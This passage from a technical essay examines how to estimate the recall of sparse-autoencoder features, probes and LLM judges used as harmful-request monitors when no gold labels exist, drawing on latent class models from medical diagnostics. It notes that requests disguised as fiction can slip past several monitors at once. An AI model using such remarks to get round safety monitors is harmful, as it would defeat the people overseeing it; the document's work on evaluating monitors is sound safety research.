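Researchers can't always tell beforehand how much prevalence will differ between populations. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* evaluates a test for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis in African livestock. The researchers planned to analyze live animals and those at abattoirs as two populations, but the observed prevalences were similar, so they merged the groups and relied on prior assumptions about one of the other tests and about prevalence.

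### How many texts a rare concept needs

With three detectors and one corpus, the invented example needs about 12,000 texts for an interval of ±10 points and about 47,000 for ±5 points. If the concept were ten times as rare, an interval of ±10 points would need about 136,000 texts. Both judges would have to read every text, but nobody would have to label any.

Smaller samples contain very few texts with some patterns. In 2,500 random texts, all three detectors would respond to about 12, and both judges would flag about 8 on which the feature was inactive. The interval for recall would be about plus or minus 22 percentage points. The estimates of the judges' own sensitivities would depend on even fewer texts. Evidence of the first judge's misses comes mainly from texts that the feature and the second judge flag but the first judge does not, and the sample would contain only 1.4 of these on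 average. A quarter of samples would contain none, and the formulas would then put the first judge's sensitivity at about 100%.

Walter and Irwig give a real example with a fairly uncommon condition. Three radiologists examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated a prevalence of 5.4% and miss rates of 24%, 36% and 25%. The first radiologist's estimated miss rate depends heavily on the 11 men whom only the other two flagged. If there had been 14 such men, the estimate would have been about 28%.

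Walter and Irwig report standard errors of 11 to 17 points for the three miss rates. Recalculating them from the published counts gives about 7 points, which still means intervals of about plus or minus 13 points.

Jaffe and colleagues warn that their estimates of sensitivity and specificity become numerically unstable when nearly all items belong to one class. Their simulations used prevalences of 50%, 65% and 80%, so the good results are weak evidence that the estimates would be accurate for a concept found in one text in a hundred.

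An LLM judge can read far more texts than a radiologist can read X-rays. If both LLM judges read the whole invented corpus, the interval would shrink to about plus or minus 1 point. That interval covers only sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if the detectors shared errors and the estimate were badly wrong.

### A test with known answers

Pepe and Janes also tried the model on 666 results from each of three tests for hearing impairment. A gold standard showed which of these results came from real impairment. They fitted the model without using the gold standard, then compared the model's estimates with it.

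| | True sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | True specificity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 66% | 84% | 60% | 87% |
| Test 2 | 63% | 76% | 64% | 87% |
| Test 3 | 75% | 90% | 46% | 69% |

Every estimate of the tests' accuracy was too high. For example, the model estimated that the first test missed 16% of impairments, when it missed 34%. The model also estimated the prevalence at 54%, when it was 42%. For the 207 results where all three tests were positive, it gave a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% were impaired. For the 162 where all three were negative, it gave a probability below 1%, but 23% were impaired.

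This happened because the tests tended to make the same errors. Pepe and Janes knew the true status, so they could test for independence directly, and the data clearly contradicted it. If the first two tests had erred independently, their true accuracies would have produced a covariance of about 0.017. The observed covariance was 0.111, so hearing impairment explained only about 15% of the association between them. The model attributes all of the association to hearing impairment and therefore greatly overestimates the tests' accuracy.

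Nobody could have found this out from the three tests without the gold standard. The model has seven unknowns and seven independent pattern shares, so it reproduced the counts exactly despite being wrong. A fourth detector would provide more pattern shares than unknowns, allowing a test of fit, though such tests also have limits. If researchers drop the independence assumption without replacing it, the data no longer determine a single answer, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes for panels of LLMs.

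In their working paper, Pepe and Janes caution strongly against using latent class analysis with only three tests. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is a little milder and requires a careful justification of how the tests' errors are related, based partly on a clear definition of the disease and on biological knowledge of what produces the test results. Many studies give no such justification. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 studies and found that most assumed the tests' errors were independent, and more than a quarter reported nothing that would let a reader check the model.

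Even when studies give a justification, it can be unconvincing. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study of typhoid tests in Nairobi, assumes independence because the three tests have different targets. But two of them detect antibodies, so a patient who has produced few antibodies could easily test negative on both. A researcher using a feature and two LLM judges would have to explain why a harmful request disguised well enough to get past one judge is no more likely than other harmful requests to get past the other judge or the feature.

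## When detectors miss the same cases

Detectors tend to share misses when some texts are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of the 10,000 harmful requests in the invented corpus are easy and half are hard. The feature fires on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, so its recall is still 60%. Two LLM judges each flag every easy request, 30% of the hard ones and, as before, 1% of the harmless texts. Among texts of the same kind (easy, hard or harmless), the three detectors err independently.

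Both judges flag all 5,000 easy requests and 450 of the hard ones. The feature fires on 4,635 of these 5,450, or 85%. Hard requests make up half of all harmful requests but only 8% of those that both judges flag, so the 85% mostly reflects the feature's recall on easy requests.

A latent class model that assumes independence gives almost the same figure.

| | Truth | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
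| Harmful requests in the corpus | 10,000 | 6,180 |
| Feature's recall | 60% | 85% |
| Harmful requests the feature misses | 4,000 | 910 |
| Feature's precision | 80% | 70% |
| Each judge's sensitivity | 65% | 94% |
| Each judge's specificity | 99% | 98.9% |

These are the estimates with unlimited data, so reading more texts would only narrow the interval around 85%. The estimated precision is too low because the model in effect classifies most hard requests as harmless, so many of the feature's hits on them count as false alarms.

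The strength of the dependence has a simple formula. Call the difference between a detector's sensitivity on easy texts and on hard ones its gap. Among texts that contain the concept, the covariance of two detectors is

covariance = share easy × share hard × first detector's gap × second detector's gap.

For the two judges this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1225, and for the feature and a judge it is 0.105. Conditional independence requires it to be zero, which happens only if at least one of the two detectors finds hard texts as often as easy ones. Two detectors that work in completely different ways can therefore still share misses if both have trouble with the same texts.

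### How large the error can be

The three hearing tests in the previous section showed this problem, and a survey shows it even more clearly. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes the survey, in which Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three questions about bad grades. They fitted a latent class model to the answers, then compared its estimates with the university's records. A miss here is a graduate who had received a D or an F but whose answer didn't reveal it.

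| Question | Miss rate, model | Miss rate, records |
|---|---|---|
| Did you ever receive a D or an F? | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| What was your worst grade? | 1.2% | 25.0% |

The model's estimates of the false-positive rates were all within a percentage point of the true rates, so nearly all of the error was in its estimates of the misses. Graduates who had forgotten a bad grade, or didn't want to admit to it, probably didn't report it however the question was worded. A researcher who asks the same LLM three versions of one question could easily get a similar result.

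Spencer extends a proof by Uebersax that explains why latent class models tend to make tests look too accurate. The proof assumes that each detector flags the model's positive class at least as often as its negative class, and that within each class, the detectors' verdicts don't depend on whether a text really contains the concept. The texts that do contain it are a mixture of the two classes, so a detector's true miss rate is an average of its miss rates in both. The model's estimate is the lower of those two rates, so it can't be above the true rate. The same argument applies to false positives.

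The second condition fails in the running example. Among the texts that the model counts as harmless, the feature fires much more often on hard requests than on texts that are actually harmless. The model therefore estimates the feature's false-positive rate at 0.22%, above the true 0.15%, although it still underestimates the miss rate. Spencer also points out that the proof applies to error rates and establishes little about misses or false positives as a share of all cases, which also depends on prevalence.

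Knowing the likely direction of the error is sometimes enough to show that a detector is inadequate. *Assessing diagnostic accuracy of onchocerciasis rapid diagnostic tests* (2026) evaluates three tests for river blindness with a model that assumes independence. The tests differ in design, but all of them detect the same antibody response, so people with few antibodies could test negative on more than one. The study therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds. Its main finding, that no test reaches the specificity the World Health Organization requires, holds even if the tests aren't independent. Likewise, if the same kind of model put a monitor's recall at 40%, a company could conclude that the monitor was inadequate, but an estimate of 85% wouldn't show that it was adequate, because the true recall could be lower.

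### Modelling the shared errors

The most direct remedy is to add the covariance to the model as another unknown. The probability that both judges flag a text containing the concept is then

Se₁ × Se₂ + covariance.

The covariance can't exceed the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two sensitivities. For the judges in the running example, this limit is 0.2275. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of tests for the bacterial disease brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, used covariance terms because its tests could not meet the independence assumption.

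Each covariance term adds an unknown to estimate. With three detectors, the basic model already has as many unknowns as there are independent pattern shares, so adding even one covariance term requires information from another source. Four detectors provide 15 independent shares for nine basic unknowns, which leaves room for at most six covariance terms. But there are 12 possible terms, one for shared misses and one for shared false positives in each of the six pairs of detectors. The researcher therefore has to decide which pairs share errors.

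Adding corpora with different prevalences doesn't solve this, however many are added. Without limits on how the detectors' errors are related, the pattern shares in each corpus are a mixture of two unknown sets of shares, one for texts with the concept and one for texts without it. Many different pairs of sets would produce the same mixtures.

Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed another remedy in 1996, a random effect. It gives each patient an unobserved score for how easy the disease is to detect, and every test's sensitivity depends on that score. In the version that Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used, a test's sensitivity for one patient is

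1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + βs)),

where s is the patient's score, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The constant α sets the sensitivity for a typical patient, and β sets how much the sensitivity varies between patients. If β is zero, the tests err independently. If β is 1 and the typical sensitivity is 65%, the middle half of patients have sensitivities between 48% and 78%. A second random effect can do the same for false positives, which patients without the disease might share because of some other infection.

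This involves far fewer unknowns than a covariance for every pair of tests, especially if all the tests have the same β, but it assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve and affects the tests in a particular way. Reporting recall also takes care, because recall is an average over all texts, whereas Keddie and colleagues estimated sensitivity for the median patient. With a median sensitivity of 65% and a β of 3, the average would be only about 57%.

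In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard name a finite mixture as the other main way to model dependence. It sorts cases into a few kinds instead of placing them on a continuous scale. A mixture of harmless texts, easy requests and hard requests would describe the running example exactly, but with three detectors it has 11 unknowns and only seven shares to estimate them from. The researcher would need at least five detectors. Four would give 15 shares for 14 unknowns, which is usually enough, but in this model different values would still fit the shares equally well.

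Zhang and Martinez, whose experiment with repeated LLM verdicts appeared in the previous section, tried to measure each item's difficulty directly, rather than infer it, by having the models rate it. The ratings explained between 0% and 35% of the excess variation in the verdicts, and less than 15% for four of the six models they could compare. A model that overlooks a disguised request probably won't rate it as difficult either.

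### Different answers from the same counts

The three descriptions of the invented corpus below give exactly the same number of texts for each of the eight patterns of verdicts.

| Assumption about the harmful requests | Number | Feature's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors err independently on all of them | 6,180 | 85% |
| Half are easy and half are hard | 10,000 | 60% |
| As above, plus 5,000 that no detector can distinguish from harmless texts | 15,000 | 40% |

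In the third row, the feature fires on 0.15% of the additional requests and each judge flags 1% of them, the same rates as for harmless texts. Moving these 5,000 texts from one class to the other therefore changes none of the counts.

Bayesian priors are a common way to choose between such descriptions, and Dendukuri and Joseph published Bayesian versions of both the covariance and the random-effects models in 2001. A prior is a judgment of how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the data. But if two descriptions predict the same counts, the data can't change their relative plausibility. A researcher who initially thinks the second row is twice as likely as the third will still think so after a billion texts, so the prior needs to be based on real knowledge of the detectors.

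The priors that Keddie and colleagues used would be too weak for a rare concept. One of them gives a 95% probability that a test's specificity is above 74%. That prior is reasonable when half the patients have the disease. At a prevalence of 1%, recall estimates can depend on whether a judge's specificity is 99% or 99.5%, and the prior provides almost no information about which value is correct.

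*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) examines this problem for medical tests. According to a summary by the NIH, the US health research agency, the estimated error rates depend on how the model represents dependence between tests, yet it is nearly impossible to tell the competing models apart.

Keddie and colleagues give a real example in which 320 patients with fever at a hospital in Thailand had five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. One test was a laboratory culture and the other four detected antibodies. In all their models, Keddie and colleagues assumed that the culture had no false positives.

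| Dependence between the antibody tests | Culture's estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Among infected patients | 60% |
| Among uninfected patients | 74% |
| Among both | 67% |

The model with dependence among both groups predicted the data best, closely followed by the other two models with dependence. The independent model fitted worst, so the data showed that the antibody tests shared errors. But the data were much less useful for choosing among the three forms of dependence, and the estimated miss rate for the culture ranged from 26% to 40% depending on that choice.

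Albert and Dodd later found that gold-standard labels for even a small percentage of cases make the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. In the invented corpus, for example, suppose a trusted reader labels 2,000 random texts from the roughly 970,000 that none of the three detectors flagged. The reader should find almost no harmful requests if the first row of the table of assumptions is correct, three or four if the second is, and about 14 if the third is.

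### Why tests of fit are little help

Researchers with four or more detectors often fit the independent model first, then test its fit by comparing the number of cases showing each pattern of detector results with the number the model predicts. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, simulated data based on three real studies and found that these tests often miss serious violations of independence at the usual sample sizes.

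The standard versions are also unreliable when some patterns are very rare, as they are when the concept is rare. Van Smeden and colleagues got better results from a parametric bootstrap, which generates many artificial datasets from the fitted model and checks how often their misfit is at least as large as that of the real data.

In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) ran a much larger simulation with four tests, of which only the first two shared misses. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, test accuracy and strength of dependence, then fitted the independent model to every dataset.

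The model overestimated the sensitivities of the first two tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and sometimes by 40. Its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivity only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, the largest sample, coverage fell to about 5%, because the intervals were narrower but the overestimation remained.

Okkaoglu and colleagues tested three common ways to detect the problem: the residual correlation plot, which shows the observed correlation between each pair of tests minus the correlation the model predicts, and two standard goodness-of-fit statistics, G² and χ². Each can show that the model fits badly overall and suggest which pair of tests is responsible.

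| Result | Residual correlations | G² | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found some misfit | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Found misfit for the pair that shared misses | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Found misfit for the two unrelated tests | 65% | 50% | 50% |

These methods therefore pointed to the wrong pair about five times as often as to the right one. For example, in one setting every test had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and half the patients had the disease. The first two tests agreed on 87% of patients, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The fitted model predicted 86% agreement for the first two tests, close to the actual figure, because it overestimated their sensitivities. But it predicted only 79% agreement for the third and fourth tests, so the misfit appeared in that pair instead.

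A researcher using a feature, a keyword rule and two LLM judges could add the wrong covariance term to the model. If only the judges missed the same cases, the plot might well suggest a covariance between the feature and the keyword rule instead. Adding that term would improve the fit without accounting for the misses the judges share.

The diagnostics did work in some settings. When the unrelated tests had 90% sensitivity and specificity and the first two had only 60%, the plot identified the right pair every time. But the estimates were already unbiased in that setting, because the agreement between the two accurate tests determined which patients the model classified as diseased. Two judges with unrelated errors could similarly make up for a feature and a keyword rule that miss the same requests, but the judges would need to be very accurate, including on hard requests.

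Okkaoglu and colleagues gave only one pair of tests a shared error. If difficulty affects every detector, the problem can be even harder to notice. Suppose a third judge like the other two reads the invented corpus. The researcher can now apply the closed-form solution to different groups of three detectors and compare the results. The feature and two judges give a prevalence of 0.62%, and the three judges give 0.61%. Both estimates are below the true figure of 1% because they leave out mostly the same hard requests. In a sample of 50,000 texts, the two estimates would differ by four or five texts.

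Hard requests are in effect a third class that the two-class model leaves out. Keddie and colleagues mention the same concern in medicine, where infected people with and without symptoms may form separate classes and bias a model that puts both in one class.

Misfit is harder to detect at low prevalence. In the 2024 simulation, the residual correlation plot showed some misfit in 82% of datasets when half the patients had the disease, but in only 66% when a fifth had it. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found that models fitted poorly at low prevalence and concluded that researchers in that case need gold-standard results for some patients. Harmful requests make up 1% of texts, so they are much rarer than the disease was in either simulation setting. A larger sample makes misfit easier to detect, but it doesn't show which model should replace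 the one that failed.

### Assuming independence or assuming a perfect judge

Keddie and colleagues conclude that a latent class model that assumes independence is still much better than the usual alternative of treating one imperfect test as the truth, even when the assumption is false. In their simulation, 500 patients took one test resembling a culture and four resembling antibody tests, and only the antibody tests shared errors. When the analysis treated the culture as perfect, its 95% intervals never contained the antibody tests' true specificities, whereas the intervals from the model that assumed independence contained them about 95% of the time.

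The results for sensitivity are less favourable to the reply. When the antibody tests shared misses, the independent model's intervals contained their true sensitivities 80% of the time, compared with 89% for intervals that treated the culture as perfect. The culture rarely gave a false positive, and its misses were unrelated to those of the antibody tests, so the infected patients it identified were a fair sample for measuring the other tests' sensitivity.

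In the running example with easy and hard requests, the feature's true recall is 60%. Treating one judge as perfect gives an estimate of 30%, and the independent model gives 85%. The independent model is slightly closer, but it overestimates recall, which is more dangerous for a company that relies on the monitor. If the judges had no false positives, treating one of them as perfect would give 76%, which is closer to the truth than the independent model's 85%. Assuming independence is therefore clearly better only when the reference has many false positives or the detectors share few misses.

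Keddie and colleagues recommend a model that allows for shared misses, even if researchers are unsure whether there are any. When the tests were independent, this model's estimates were at most 2% less precise. When they also allowed for shared false positives, they had to discard 3% to 13% of the datasets because the calculation did not converge reliably. The estimates for the culture also became much less precise.

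### Asking one judge many times

The cheapest way to get more verdicts on a text is to ask the same LLM again, but on the balanced half of Zhang and Martinez's benchmark, ten verdicts were worth fewer than two independent ones. They calculated this from the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same item, among items with the same true answer:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of verdicts. On that half of the benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ ρ. For one judge with 26 billion parameters, ρ was 0.88, so ten verdicts were worth 1.12 independent ones and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.14. The correlation had no apparent relation to the model's size.

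The standard model's intervals for the false acceptance rate (the judges' false-positive rate) never contained the true value because the model assumes that a judge's ten verdicts on an item are independent. A consistent judge gives the same verdict all ten times on most items, whether or not it is right. If the verdicts were independent, only a very accurate judge would be this consistent. The standard model therefore underestimated the sum of the two error rates in every setting, by a median of 31 percentage points.

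Zhang and Martinez replaced it with a beta-binomial model, which resembles a random effect. Each item has its own probability of a yes verdict, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The distribution's average depends on whether the true answer is yes or no, and another unknown, ρ, describes how much the items vary. When ρ is unknown, the model needs at least five verdicts per item to have a single solution for almost all possible values.

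On the balanced half, the new model's 95% intervals contained the actual false acceptance rate in 90% of settings. This is a large improvement, but it came mostly from much wider intervals, which averaged 53 percentage points compared with about 4 for the standard model. On the harder half, only 57% of the intervals contained the actual rate, mainly because some judges there did no better than chance.

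The new model is also less reliable when verdicts are very strongly correlated. In simulations with ten verdicts per item, its intervals for the sum of the error rates contained the true value 95% of the time when ρ was 0.25, but only 56% when it was 0.75 and 36% when it was 0.90. Zhang and Martinez calculated these intervals differently from those on the benchmark, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, with the benchmark's standard prompt, ρ was above 0.7 for six of the seven judges. If a judge gives the same verdict every time it evaluates an item, ten verdicts contain no more information than one, and no model can recover the judge's error rates from them.

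The experiment covered 250 items from one family of benchmarks, and the largest judge had 32 billion parameters. The correlations could differ for stronger models or for judgements about harmful content. The experiment also measured only how consistent each judge was with itself, not how often different LLMs make the same mistakes, which is what matters for a panel of different judges.

### Choosing detectors that fail differently

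The study of livestock tests repeats the advice to combine, where possible, tests that measure different physiological responses. For text, people can confirm a second detector's positives, as in capture-recapture, and then measure the feature's recall on them. The most important question is whether the second detector tends to miss the same texts as the feature.

| Second detector | Finds easy requests | Finds hard requests | Feature's apparent recall |
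|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge from the running example | 100% | 30% | 76% |
| Equally good at both | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Better at hard requests | 20% | 60% | 45% |

The second detector in the table finds only 40% of harmful requests, compared with 65% for the LLM judge, yet it gives the correct recall. A researcher who chooses the detector that is most accurate on a benchmark of mostly easy requests could get a worse estimate.

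Asking the same LLM again is the weakest choice, and the survey of graduates suggests that rewording the question may not help much. A different LLM is probably better, especially one from another company with different training data. But many models learn from similar text, and a request disguised as fiction may mislead several of them for the same reason. Researchers would need to measure how often the models miss the same confirmed harmful requests, including disguised ones, before treating the models as independent.

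A feature from another SAE trained on the same model shares some of the original feature's misses but may catch others. If absorption causes a miss, the second SAE may divide up the concepts differently and have a feature that fires. If the model has no internal representation of the concept when it processes the text, every SAE trained on that model will probably miss it. A linear probe will probably miss it too, although absorption doesn't affect the probe because it reads the model's activations directly. A probe trained mostly on blunt requests is also likely to miss indirect ones.

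Using a feature from a different model avoids depending on one model's activity, but the two models may still represent the concept in similar ways. Bricken and colleagues matched features between two separately trained models and found one pair whose activations had a correlation of 0.91. The two features are very similar, but the correlation alone doesn't show that they miss the same texts. If we treat both features as either on or off and assume that neither has false positives, the two cases below would both give a correlation of 0.91.

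| Each feature's recall | Texts both features miss, among those that one misses |
|---|---|
| 91% | 9% |
| 60% | 87% |

The features may miss the concept independently, or they may miss it in nearly the same texts. Their correlation reflects how often they fire together. To find out which possibility holds, we need texts that contain the concept but on which at least one of the features does not fire.

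Keyword rules don't use a model, so their mistakes have a different cause. They still detect blunt requests most easily, because these usually contain the obvious words, so a keyword rule and a feature can share most of their misses on disguised requests. A rule is more useful when it targets a known weakness of the feature. Karne found that features often fail to fire on Serbian written in Cyrillic, so a list of Cyrillic keywords could find requests that the feature misses.

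Information from outside the request may help most. A disguised request for help making a weapon can still produce a reply with plain instructions, so a judge that reads only the reply might find hard requests more easily than one that reads the request. It would do worse on blunt requests that the model refuses without repeating what the user asked for. Like the detector in the last row of the table of second detectors, it would make the feature's recall look too low, while an ordinary judge would make it look too high. A researcher with good evidence that the two judges err in these opposite directions could infer that the true recall lies between the two estimates.

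## Choosing a method, testing it and reporting a range

The best way to estimate a feature's recall depends on how common the concept is and how to tell whether a text contains it. A short program can recognise Arabic script and most readers can recognise a text about football, but experts may disagree about whether a request is harmful. The table below matches methods to four kinds of feature. Its label counts are chosen to give a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points or slightly narrower, assuming a recall of about 60%.

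| Kind of feature | Method | Deciding assumption | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters or tokens | A program labels every token | The program's rule matches the concept | None |
| Common concept that people recognise (10% of texts) | People label random firing and silent texts | The readers are right | 200 firing, 550 silent |
| Rare safety concept (1% of texts) | An LLM judge sorts the silent texts, and people label some that it flags and some that it doesn't | The readers are right, and the judge leaves few misses unflagged | 500 firing, 2,000 silent |
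| Abstract concept with no agreed definition | Researchers choose one or more definitions, then use the method for a concept that common | The definition suits the people who will use the figure | A pilot of about 100 texts, then as above |

For features defined by script or spelling, a program can label millions of tokens, so sampling error is negligible. The remaining uncertainty is about the rule the program uses, which may be too narrow. The DNA rule, for example, missed sequences containing spaces. Reading a hundred random tokens that match the rule and a hundred that don't will reveal gross errors.

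If a tenth of texts contain the concept and recall is 60%, about one in 23 of the texts where the feature doesn't activate is a miss, so labeling 550 of them should reveal about 24 misses. A latent class model would avoid this labeling, but it would add an assumption about shared errors that nobody could check without similar labeling.

An LLM judge is worth using for a rare concept, but the texts it doesn't flag can leave recall very uncertain. Suppose a set of one million texts contains only 1,000 harmful requests, and the feature and the judge have the same error rates as in the stratified example. The feature then has 600 hits and 400 misses, and the judge flags 335 of the misses. A reader who labels 1,500 unflagged texts will usually find no misses, but there could still be nearly 2,000 among all the unflagged texts, so recall could be anywhere from about 21% to 64%. To raise the lower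 limit to 50%, the reader would have to label about 11,000 unflagged texts without finding a miss. A company that can't label that many can still publish the upper limit, which shows that the feature misses more than a third of harmful requests.

For an abstract concept such as manipulation, it makes sense to check whether readers agree before estimating anything. Two readers who judge the same 100 texts can estimate their rate of agreement to within about 10 percentage points. Most of these texts should be ones that at least one detector flags, because readers will agree that nearly all random texts are irrelevant. The section *Deciding what counts as a miss* describes what to do if they keep disagreeing. Medicine has the same difficulty with mental health, where standards for diagnosis are especially scarce, according to *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for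 assessing diagnostic tests*. That study proposes latent class models as a solution, but somebody still has to define the condition.

Researchers should write down the target themselves, because an automatic description of a feature can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a feature that distinguished Italian subjects from others. When one example of each was picked at random, the feature was more active on the Italian one 98.9% of the time. A language model had described this feature as "names of researchers and scientific authors". The feature's recall for that description would probably be poor, and would not indicate its recall for Italian subjects.

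### Testing an estimator with hidden labels

No published study appears to have applied latent class analysis to SAE features or probes, so we don't know how well it estimates their recall. Researchers could find out by using features whose true recall they can calculate and hiding the labels from the estimator. A test might go as follows:

1. Choose features whose labels a program can compute, such as the Arabic-script and first-letter features, and calculate each one's true recall.
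2. Choose other detectors that don't use the program's rule and that make mistakes about as often as the detectors in the intended application.
3. Remove texts with the concept at random until its prevalence is realistic, such as 1%. This leaves the expected recall unchanged.
4. Give the estimator only the detectors' verdicts, and record its estimate and 95% interval.
5. Compare the estimates with the true recall over many features. Record the average error, its direction and how many intervals contain the truth.

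The second step is the hardest. A current LLM would recognise Arabic script almost perfectly, and nearly any estimator works when the judges are perfect. To detect first letters, one could use a small LLM, a probe on an early layer and a feature from another SAE. Because the researcher has the labels, they can measure how often these detectors miss the same tokens. They can then choose a set that shares many misses, since independent errors alone don't test an estimator seriously.

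With one feature for each of the 26 letters, correct 95% intervals should miss the true recall for one or two letters. If the letters were independent, five or more misses would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The letters aren't fully independent because the test would use the same detectors for all of them, so it would be better to repeat it with several SAEs and sets of detectors.

With artificial data, researchers can vary how hard concepts are to detect. In *SynthSAEBench*, a concept can be strongly or weakly present in an activation, and weak instances are hard to distinguish from the interference of other concepts. When the strengths varied more, F1 fell for every type of SAE. Several SAEs trained on the same data would probably miss many of the same weak instances, much as LLM judges may all miss disguised requests. A researcher could increase this variation gradually to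 see when the estimator fails. This would test only the statistics, because LLM judges cannot read artificial activations.

The closest published test is by Zhang and Martinez, who compared their models' estimates with human labels that the models had not used. Their beta-binomial model's prevalence estimates were off by an average of 34 percentage points when sensitivity plus specificity minus one was below 0.2, and by about 3 points when it was above 0.8. An error of 3 points is small in their data, where a quarter or half of the answers were correct. But it would be three times the prevalence of harmful requests in the invented corpus, which is why the third step matters.

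Zhang and Martinez also tried giving the model some human labels. In settings where the judges scored about 0.16 on the same measure, labelling 5% of the answers reduced the average error from 29 points to 3. This result exaggerates the value of a few labels, because they picked the labelled answers so that the share of correct ones nearly matched the share in the whole sample, which nearly reveals the prevalence. They acknowledge that labelling randomly chosen answers would have helped less.

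In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) simulated three judges deciding whether an AI agent had completed its tasks. As the judges' errors became more dependent, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. An estimate that also used human labels for a random 10% of the tasks stayed within 1 point on average. Ameur and colleagues recommend random human checks as the default, and would use the panel of judges only to see how much the answer depends on its assumptions. That seems right for feature recall too, and any test of a label-free estimator should compare it with random labelling.

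### Whether success on simple features carries over

If an estimator fails on first letters, there is little reason to trust it on harmful requests. Success on first letters is much weaker evidence that it will work on harmful requests. A first-letter feature may miss a token because another feature has absorbed it, which should not make the token harder for an LLM judge to label. But disguising a harmful request may cause both the feature and the judge to miss it. An estimator that relies on their errors being independent could therefore work on first letters and fail on harmful requests.

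A judge's error rates can vary widely even within one task. Ameur and colleagues cite, but didn't rerun, an earlier analysis in which three LLM judges assessed records of AI agents using websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Error rates measured on the short records would have been wrong for the long ones, though length may not be the cause of the difference.

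Estimating separate error rates for each kind of record takes many labels. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided records into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures of each kind. The kinds that met this requirement covered only 21% of the records of interest with 600 labels, and 80% with 4,800.

Tests on concepts between spelling and harm would be more informative. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) collected 61 labelled classification tasks, such as sentiment and language identification, to check whether SAEs had features for them. The same labels could be hidden from an estimator and then used to test it. The paper warns that such a collection relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The tasks also cover only concepts that people were able to label, so good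 results on all 61 would still leave doubt about concepts that people can't agree on.

For harmful requests, the most relevant test uses a random sample of the actual traffic, with human labels withheld from the estimator. A sample large enough to test the estimator well could also be used to estimate recall directly. It makes sense to pay for this sample once if the company then plans to use the estimator every week on similar traffic, and to repeat the test when the traffic, the model or the judges change.

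### Limits that need no independence

A researcher who can't justify any particular assumption about shared errors can still calculate limits on recall. The difficult part is prevalence, and *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* gives a short proof that the judges' verdicts alone can't narrow it down at all. Suppose that 30% of texts contain the concept, and that every combination of verdicts is exactly as common among those texts as among the rest. The verdicts then don't help distinguish texts that contain the concept from those that don't, but their counts can still match the observed ones exactly. The same argument works for any other prevalence.

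Adding more texts or judges doesn't help. Assuming that judges flag texts with the concept at least as often as other texts doesn't help either, because the two rates could still be equal. A procedure would have to return an interval of 0% to 100% in at least nine out of ten samples for its 95% intervals to be valid under all these possibilities.

Evidence from outside the verdicts is therefore essential, but it need only show that a judge is at least so good. Let w be the share of texts that the judge flags, a its minimum sensitivity, b its minimum specificity and π the prevalence. The judge flags at least a share a of the texts with the concept, so w ≥ aπ. At most, it flags all the texts with the concept and a share 1 − b of the others, so w ≤ π + (1 − b)(1 − π). Solving both for π gives

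**(w + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ prevalence ≤ w ÷ a.**

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. Like the Rogan-Gladen estimate, this allows the judge and the feature to miss the same texts, but it doesn't require exact error rates.

Recall equals precision times the firing rate, divided by prevalence, so an interval for prevalence gives an interval for recall. In the invented corpus, precision times the firing rate is 0.6%, so recall is 0.6% divided by prevalence.

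| Reference | Texts flagged | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Prevalence | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.89% | 80% | 98.5% | 0.40% to 2.36% | 25% to 100% |
| Both judges must flag | 0.82% | 75% | 99.95% | 0.77% to 1.09% | 55% to 78% |

Both intervals contain the true recall of 60%, but the first is almost useless. A false-positive rate of 1.5% could account for most of the single judge's flags, leaving too few to establish that the feature misses anything. The "all" rule gives a more useful interval because its false positives are very rare.

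Calculating limits from several references can also reveal a mistake. If a researcher wrongly believed that the single judge had a specificity of at least 99.9%, the formula would give a prevalence of at least 1.79%, but the "all" rule gives at most 1.09%. No prevalence satisfies both limits, so at least one of the assumed minimums must be wrong.

### What the minimums cost

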